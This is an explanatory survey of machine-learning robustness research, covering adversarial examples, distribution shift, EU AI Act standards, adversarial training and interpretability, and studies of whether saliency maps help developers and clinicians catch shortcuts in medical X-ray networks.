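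Developers can still use partial knowledge. For example, rotating a digit slightly leaves it the same digit, so they can train networks on rotated copies. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### Noise in the laboratory, new pictures in the world

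The definitions so far involve altering an existing image, but a hospital that buys a new scanner gets entirely new images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to altered images predicts robustness to new ones, using 204 ImageNet networks and 213 test conditions. The conditions included simulated fog and snow, blur, adversarial examples, and unmodified photographs from new sources.

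They first had to decide what to measure. Suppose network A gets 80 percent right on the usual test and 75 percent on new photographs, while B gets 90 and 76. B is better on the new photographs, but A loses less accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare each network with ordinary networks that have the same usual score:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the usual test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the accuracy expected on the new photographs from an ordinary network with the same $\text{acc}_1$. They call ρ effective robustness. If ordinary networks that score 80 on the usual test usually score 70 on the new photographs, and those that score 90 usually score 80, then A has an effective robustness of 5 points and B of −4. Without this correction, almost any gain in general accuracy looks like a gain in robustness.

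ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs from an attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets. All the ordinary networks did worse on the new one, and their old scores predicted their new scores almost perfectly. Among the other networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions such as blur and fog, and of −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help predict the other.) Training on far more data helped a little. In the best case it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but another network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

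There were exceptions. Networks trained against adversarial examples were more stable across neighbouring frames of a video, where the picture barely changes. On one set of videos, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But the training had lowered their general accuracy so much that ordinary networks still did better on the hardest frames. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without that training.

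These results come from image classifiers of 2020 and earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer systems. The comparison still counts against treating robustness as a single quantity, because the same training helped with paintings and did almost nothing for ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues add that this is no reason to abandon research on adversarial examples, since deliberate attacks are a security problem even if resisting them does not help a network handle images from new cameras.

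### Fog and a new scanner

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, suggest a definition general enough to cover all these cases. They require anyone who calls something robust to specify four things. The *target* is what should stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

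$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M = m)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

where $D$ is the domain, α the tolerance and $d$ a measure of how much the target has changed. The notation $do(M = m)$ means that somebody sets the modifier to the value $m$, or could do so in principle.

Local robustness fits this scheme, as do requirements that a car company or a hospital might set. The figures for fog and the scanner are only illustrations:

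| | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | The label | Pixel values | Changes no larger than ε | None |
| Fog | Share of nearby pedestrians detected | Density of the fog | Visibility of 100 metres or more | 1 percentage point |
| New scanner | AUC for pneumonia | Type of scanner | Four models the hospital may buy | 0.02 |

Suppose the car's network detects 99 percent of nearby pedestrians in clear weather, 98.2 percent when visibility is 100 metres and 91 percent when it is 60 metres. The network meets the requirement in the table but would fail if the domain extended to 60 metres. Whether it is robust to fog therefore depends on how much fog the domain includes.

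In very thick fog, the image may contain no trace of the pedestrian, in which case no detector could find her. Extending the domain to include such fog makes sense only with a different target, such as whether the car slows enough to stop within the visible distance. So the right target for safety may be a property of the whole car rather than of the network.

The scanner example shows why Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in terms of causes. To find out whether the scanner matters, the hospital has to change the scanner and keep everything else the same, for instance by randomly assigning similar patients to the old and new machines. The Covid-19 network whose AUC fell sharply on images from a new source clearly was not robust to that change. But the patients, the machines and the way staff took the X-rays may all have differed, so a hospital can't tell from the fall alone which of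 them was responsible, and it needs to know that to repair the network. Fog is harder to arrange, so developers often simulate it, but the ImageNet results suggest that success with simulated fog may not carry over to the road.

The scheme covers more than images. It also applies when people change their behaviour in response to a model, as when loan applicants learn what raises their scores, and the target can be an explanation instead of a prediction. But its strictness may not suit every purpose. The condition must hold for every $m$ in the domain, so a rare dense fog counts as much as a common mist. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, which weight each situation by how likely it is. A worst-case requirement is reasonable for a car that might kill someone, but a developer who has to meet it may spend a lot of effort on conditions that rarely occur.

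Freiesleben and Grote also accept that the user chooses the domain and tolerance, and that the choice depends on the context. A company could abuse this by choosing a narrow domain and a generous tolerance, then truthfully calling its network robust. A network that finds no pedestrians in either clear weather or fog would also count as stable, which is why they say robustness is worth asking about only once a model performs well under its training conditions. Their definition makes it possible to check a claim of robustness, but someone still has to judge whether the claim is strong enough for the intended use.

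### "Any circumstances"

European law leaves most of these choices open. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It doesn't specify any thresholds or tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves developers with little idea of what they have to demonstrate.

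A law that covers both exam grading and medical scanners can hardly list the conditions each system must handle, so legislators left the details to technical standards. The main existing standard on the robustness of neural networks is a report from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, which Europe has adopted. It describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the domain is everything that could happen. Taken literally, this definition excludes every useful system. For example, no network can keep detecting pedestrians when mud covers the camera lens. Developers will presumably read the definition as "any circumstances that matter", so they still have to decide which circumstances matter.

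Tamponi and colleagues want standards to specify what must stay stable, and under which disturbances, depending on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers used six kinds of adversarial attack to test a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies used AUC to measure how much performance fell, but a good result on one test would be weak evidence of a good result on the other.

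The comparison supports their case against one general test, but it also suggests a danger in leaving the choice of test to context. A developer who can decide that only attacks are "relevant" can avoid a test the network might fail. Tissue slides vary between laboratories too, so a hospital might reasonably want the cancer network tested on both kinds of change.

The wording of standards matters because a developer who follows an official European standard under the act is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. If the standard lets developers choose their own disturbances, the maker of an X-ray network could add artificial noise to old images, report a small loss of accuracy and never test the network on images from another scanner. In its formal request for standards, the Commission asked for specifications suited to particular uses where relevant, and for procedures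 that others can verify. But Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the work in late 2025 and found that it still concentrated on general rules. The standards were originally due in April 2025, and their lateness helped delay the high-risk duties.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding a detailed catalogue of disturbances for each field. Developers could suggest new tests as technology changes, and the standards bodies would maintain the catalogues. Any catalogue will be incomplete, and developers may tune their networks to whatever it contains. But a catalogue for chest X-rays could already include changes known to cause trouble, such as a different hospital, scanner or mix of patients.

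## Does making a network robust make it more interpretable?

Training a network to resist adversarial examples made by small changes to pixels tends to make its saliency maps look more like the picture, and people can often recognise the object in them. Some researchers hope this means that robustness and interpretability go together, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim about saliency maps. Whether such maps make the network easier to understand depends on the definition of interpretability.

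### Training against an attacker

The usual way to make a network locally robust, so that small changes to an input don't alter its answer, is adversarial training:

1. Take a labelled picture from the training data.
2. Search for the change, within a limit ε, that increases the network's loss the most.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture.
4. Repeat with other pictures, searching again each time because the weights have changed.

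In symbols, the developers look for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, δ the change and $\ell$ the loss.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks in this way and calculated how sensitive the loss was to each pixel. Maps of this sensitivity looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks they followed edges and other features that people would notice. The researchers also made much larger changes to pictures, always in the direction that most increased the loss. This produced noisy versions of the original picture with ordinary networks, but with robust networks it often produced something that a person would place in another class.

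They suggest this happens because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should rely on features closer to the ones people use. But their evidence consists of example pictures, and they call these experiments "only exploratory". *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) also reports less noisy maps after a different kind of robust training, though these were also judged by eye.

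The training also made the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network got 92.2 percent right. Tsipras and colleagues compared it with networks trained to withstand changes of different sizes:

| Limit per pixel, in steps out of 255 | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Robust network, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
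| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At the largest limit, the robust network made more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the ordinary one and still failed on most attacked pictures.

A simple mathematical model shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose one strong feature matches the correct label 95 percent of the time. Many weak features are each barely better than a guess, but their average is right more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker can shift every weak feature slightly towards the wrong label, which reverses their average, but can't flip the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is $e$, then

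$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{0.95}{1-0.95} \times e = 19e$$

A classifier that is 99 percent accurate without an attack can therefore be at most 19 percent accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy does not always hold. When training data were scarce, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off across 18 ImageNet networks, where smaller changes to an image could generally fool the more accurate networks. One possible reason is that a network has to react to small differences to distinguish dog breeds. The paper attributes its disagreement with earlier work partly to different definitions of robustness.

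### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks use real patterns in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns a picture into a number. With the two possible labels written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

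$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

If the first average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the second average is −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary pictures but points to the wrong answer under attack. Ordinary training still leads a network to use it, because the loss doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones.

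To test whether the fragile features are real, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", though to a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They trained a new network on a whole collection of photographs relabelled in this way.
4. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

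When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network got 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

Some of this success could have come from visible features, because the alterations might have made them match the new labels slightly. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that this effect could account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely answers this objection. Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call real dogs cats, but the new network still got 43.7 percent right.

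They also tried to remove the fragile features by building pictures that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable robustness, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the data.

This explanation probably doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that doesn't exploit such features. A new network can't learn to classify real pictures from that set. Calling the patterns invisible may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images, though guessing from a list of labels is easier than noticing the pattern unprompted.

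If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an ordinary network's noisy saliency map may be faithful, because the network responds to patterns that look like noise to people. Smoothing the map would make it easier to read but hide patterns the network uses. They conclude that developers can't get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the network. This is the best argument for a link between robustness and interpretability, because adversarial training changes the network itself rather than just its explanation.

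A robust feature may not be medically relevant, however. If a hospital prints a large marker in the corner of its X-rays, small changes to pixels will not erase it, so adversarial training does little to stop a network from relying on it. At best, a clearer map might help a radiologist notice that the network was using the marker.

### When the map looks like the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced judgements by eye with a number. They defined the alignment between a picture $x$ and its saliency map $g$ as

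$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each pixel by the matching entry in the map and adding up the results. For a linear classifier with two classes and no added constant, the map is the list of weights, and α equals the Euclidean distance from the picture to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with values 3 and 4. If the weights are also 3 and 4, the score is 9 + 16 = 25 and the size of the weights is 5, so the distance is 25/5 = 5. If the weights are −3 and 4, the score is −9 + 16 = 7 and the distance is only 7/5 = 1.4. An attacker has to change the picture most when the map has the same pattern as the picture.

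Deep networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues tested whether the relation holds for them too. They trained networks with varying penalties for sensitivity to small changes, and estimated the distance to the boundary by attacking 1,000 pictures per network. On ImageNet, the networks with larger median distances also had higher median alignment. But within any one network, they saw no correlation between distance and alignment across pictures. A doctor therefore couldn't conclude from a clear map that the network's answer for that patient was hard to change.

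On handwritten digits the results were almost the reverse. Distance and alignment were closely related from picture to picture, but across networks the alignment stopped rising once the networks became fairly robust. Etmann and colleagues attribute both results to how close to linear the networks are. An accurate ImageNet network has to be very non-linear, which weakens the relation for individual pictures. Their penalty seems to have made those networks more linear, while the digit networks started out close to linear and became less so.

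Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, as they acknowledge. In images of white digits on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero. If a network recognises a 3 partly because the left-hand strokes of an 8 are missing, a good map should mark the empty area, but marking it can't increase the sum in the formula. Converting a picture to another colour scale also changes the alignment. A map identical to the picture would get the highest possible score without showing a radiologist which part of the lung mattered.

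### When the explanation changes and the answer doesn't

The explanation for a network's answer can change even when the answer stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a picture that would alter the explanation as much as possible without altering the label. In one case, a network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the change, but the most important area on the saliency map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

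They tested three ways of making saliency maps on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Even random changes of 8 steps per pixel left less than 30 percent overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after, but the overall shape of the map mostly stayed intact. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but it was vulnerable too.

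Explanations based on training examples had the same weakness. For a photograph of a sunflower, the most influential training pictures were originally of other sunflowers and yellow petals. After an attack, they were of pink and red roses, even though the network classified the photograph as a sunflower with more confidence than before.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the methods. A saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact picture, and it may be correct for both the original and the altered version. The sensitivity changes because the network's response curves sharply between the two. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so its map can't change. The researchers therefore suggest limiting how non-linear a network can become. Near-linearity may partly explain both stable explanations and the readable maps of robust networks,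 though the results on digits show that robust training doesn't always make a network more linear.

The direction that most changed the explanation map was usually close to perpendicular to the direction that most changed the prediction. A guarantee that the label will stay the same therefore doesn't ensure that the map will. A doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy needs guarantees for both the label and the map.

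Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find meaningful features in a network's activations, have a similar problem. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the features found in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They changed or added only one token (a word or part of a word) and compared the most active features before and after. In the main results, only about 20 to 30 percent of the original features typically remained among the most active. When the researchers targeted individual features, they could switch off about 90 percent of them. They consistently failed only when trying to switch on the features that were least active to begin with, many of which probably never respond to anything.

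Changing a word can change the meaning of a sentence, especially a short one, and most of the prompts had 30 tokens or fewer. Li and colleagues checked for this with probes trained to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This suggests the models still represented the general meaning, but one broad property is much easier to preserve than a long list of detailed features. The attacks were also aimed at the autoencoder, so the result doesn't show that probes would still work under an attack aimed at them.

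The researchers also asked another language model to replace one word with a synonym. This reduced the overlap to between 66 and 73 percent, but it never switched any of the selected features on or off. For someone interpreting individual features, ordinary rewording may therefore be less of a risk than a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues say their results are not a case against sparse autoencoders, and they hope researchers will find ways to separate reliable features from noise.

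### Too many features for the space

Networks might also be opaque and fragile for the same reason. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions in its activations. That would explain why some neurons respond to both cat faces and cars.

It could also help an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) writes the value a network reads for feature $j$ as its true value plus interference from the others:

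$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. If two directions are perpendicular, the term in angle brackets is zero and the features don't interfere.

Suppose the direction for "pneumonia" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 unrelated features. A normal X-ray activates two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the pneumonia reading. The network can cancel this by subtracting 0.3 and setting negative results to zero. But if an attacker activates 12 of them, the reading is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, higher than the 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 that pneumonia alone would produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that the network's correction works only while the total interference stays small. Interference is usually small in natural data because few features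 are active together, but an attacker can choose combinations that natural data never contain.

Networks clearly have to share directions to some extent, because no space can hold more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image network, chooses among 1,000 categories using 512 values, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Sharing directions makes interference possible, but these numbers don't show how much of a real network's fragility interference causes. Work from 2022 demonstrated attacks of this kind in toy models, which is weaker evidence about large ones.

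The superposition hypothesis also differs from the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who trace fragility to patterns in the data rather than to how a network stores what it has learned. If interference is the whole explanation, it has to account for why networks trained on relabelled images of dogs learned to recognise real cats. Both causes could operate together, since Ilyas and colleagues allow for causes besides their own. An experiment could help separate them by reducing the overlap between features while keeping the training data the same, then measuring whether the network becomes harder to attack and its neurons easier to interpret.

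We can't answer the second part of that question from readable gradients, because they describe how the whole network responds to a picture, not what any single neuron does. A more direct test would be to show people the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, then ask them to predict which new pictures will also activate it. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Etmann and colleagues asked people to make predictions. Other improvements don't necessarily make a network easier to understand either. The main finding of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) is that making vision networks bigger is not enough.

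## Do explanations help people catch errors in medical and driving systems?

A saliency map can prevent an accident only if somebody looks at it, notices a mistake and acts on it. A developer may have weeks to do this, and can alter the image and run the network again. A doctor has a few minutes for each patient, and a person in a moving car may have a second or two. The evidence that explanations help is strongest for developers, though even they seem to need some idea of what errors to look for.

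### Developers looking for shortcuts

Test scores provided most of the evidence about the pneumonia networks that did worse at outside hospitals. According to *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from the two combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. More surprisingly, it scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

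The network did better on the combined test because it could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH's. Roughly 92 percent of the sick patients in the combined test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and 80 percent of the others came from the NIH. Suppose someone ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient and tossed a coin within each hospital. The chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one would be about

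$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

The researchers tried such a ranking, which ignores the X-rays completely, and got 0.861.

They then built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-back images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on held-back images and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference between hospitals caused the problem, and getting it did not require a saliency map.

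The researchers made heatmaps for a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. Some of these highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A pneumonia network could use the same token, but the heatmaps didn't show whether it did. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence. The researchers discovered another clue only by looking through the X-rays themselves, where they saw that one Mount Sinai department stored its images with the colours inverted.

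Saliency maps contributed more in a study of Covid-19 networks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in a way that was common early in the pandemic. They took X-rays of Covid-19 patients from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific publications, and X-rays of other patients from the NIH. The networks could then use any systematic difference between the two sources, instead of signs of the disease, to tell the groups apart. On images from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

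That loss didn't show what was wrong. The saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked arrows, image edges and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between an image from a Covid-19 patient and one from another patient. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose or fell depending on which letters the image had, and they changed significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, presumably because technicians at the two sources positioned patients differently.

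DeGrave and colleagues also found that outside testing can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, because the score doesn't fall. For example, their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at either source. If Covid-19 were more common among men at both, a network could use sex to improve its predictions and still pass the outside test. They conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such systems. This is a strong argument for inspection, but the maps were only part of the investigation. The researchers suspected the networks because of the outside test, used the maps to decide what to alter, and confirmed through the alterations that the networks used it.

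Developers may find shortcuts more easily when the inputs have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. People who examined it found that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. It is easy to see that this would mislead doctors if the pattern of visits changed. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show what the network detected there.

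### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Some saliency methods fail a basic test of whether their maps depend on what a network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones, and some of the maps barely changed. These maps can look convincing because they follow the outlines in the picture, but they contain little information about the network.

A method can pass this test and still miss an unexpected fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who has no reason to suspect that the network she received relies on a hospital tag. To recreate her situation, they planted shortcuts in training data. In a dataset for estimating bone age, they pasted a tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. Other shortcuts were a pattern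 of stripes and a slight blur in the background.

They confirmed that a network relied on the tag by adding it to X-rays that the network had put in other age groups:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{tag}}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original X-ray and $x_{\text{tag}}$ is the same X-ray with the tag. If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays into the youngest group, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as dependent on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut.

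The researchers could then compare explanations of a faulty network with explanations of a normal one. Feature attributions usually revealed the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about the shortcut and chose an X-ray that contained it. The attributions were less effective at revealing the blur. An engineer who didn't know about the shortcut might well pick X-rays without it, and on those, no method reliably distinguished the faulty network from the normal one. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by marking shortcuts that a network did not use.

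Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. For those who had been warned, only a method that measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

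*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation. Both conclusions could be right, because an explanation can contain information that a computer can extract but an engineer would overlook. If so, developers might do better to compare explanations automatically than to look through them one by one.

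They can also search for shortcuts in the training data before they have a network to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models, called detectives, that are each built to detect a single property, such as how sharp an image is. If the sharpness detective can tell Covid-19 X-rays from others, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This method also depends on somebody suspecting the right property, but a team can build up a list of properties and check every new dataset for them.

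### Does a sensible map mean a correct diagnosis?

Hospitals may show doctors a heatmap next to each diagnosis, in the hope that they will notice when the network has used the wrong part of the image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well such maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to provide a human comparison. The researchers measured how well an outline $A$ matched a reference outline $B$ by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover:

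$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two outlines of 100 pixels that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50/150, or about 0.33. All seven saliency methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The best, Grad-CAM, had an average overlap 26.6 percent lower than theirs, and its most important pixel fell inside the reference outline 29.4 percent less often. It did especially badly on small or complicated shapes, but its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two of the ten findings.

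These results are hard to interpret because either the network or the saliency method can cause a poor map. One network detected medical devices such as tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the most important pixel on its map was on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. The network may have recognised devices by something else in the image, or the map may have misrepresented what the network used.

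For safety, it matters more whether a strange saliency map signals a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks with different designs on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, so doctors would have had many errors to catch.

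The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 60 percent of the map's total falls on a chest that covers 40 percent of the picture, $E$ is 1.5. A sensible-looking map should have a high $E$, and a map that marks a corner token should have a low one. They compared $E$ with the network's own confidence, measured by how far its output was from the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the AUC of each measure for telling one network's correct reports from its false alarms:

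| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Map's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

Confidence was modestly useful for detecting errors at every hospital. The maps helped only in Hanoi, and less than confidence did. When the researchers combined $E$ with confidence in a formula fitted to NIH data, the gain was never more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital. In Hanoi, the formula made error detection slightly worse for the network in the table. The formula counted concentrated maps as a sign of error because, after adjusting for confidence, NIH reports with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, whereas in Hanoi concentration was a sign that a report was correct.

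Chapagai and colleagues suspect that this reversal came largely from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital. Their Grad-CAM maps passed the test with random weights, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. But a confident false alarm also rests on what the network treats as strong evidence, and that evidence is usually in the chest too. For networks of the kind in the table, adding up the values $M$ at all the points $(u,v)$ of the full map gives the network's own score again:

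$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = N\,(z - b)$$

Here $z$ is the score for the finding, $b$ is a constant and $N$ is the number of points. The map shows where the evidence is but provides no independent check on whether the evidence is right.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns of a similar problem outside imaging, where the main factors behind a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. It recommends comparing how those factors are distributed in each group. This is useful for a team with many labelled cases, but a doctor with one patient can't make that comparison.

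Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number and did not show the maps to doctors. A radiologist might notice something that $E$ does not capture, such as a bright patch on the wrong lung.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice AI errors. Its online experiment included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the patients' X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

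Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heatmaps as well. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points:

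| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps marked irrelevant features such as low bone density. e-HAIL's article of the same title shows a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

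The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians well below their accuracy without AI. A hospital that relied on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model would be taking a serious risk.

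This result may not apply to every hospital. The participants answered a survey instead of treating patients, and their median age was 34. The Hospitalist reports that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better, which seems likely for radiologists, who read X-rays all day. The network's faults in the experiment were also unusually visible, and it would probably be harder to catch a network that relied on a subtle shortcut inside the lungs.

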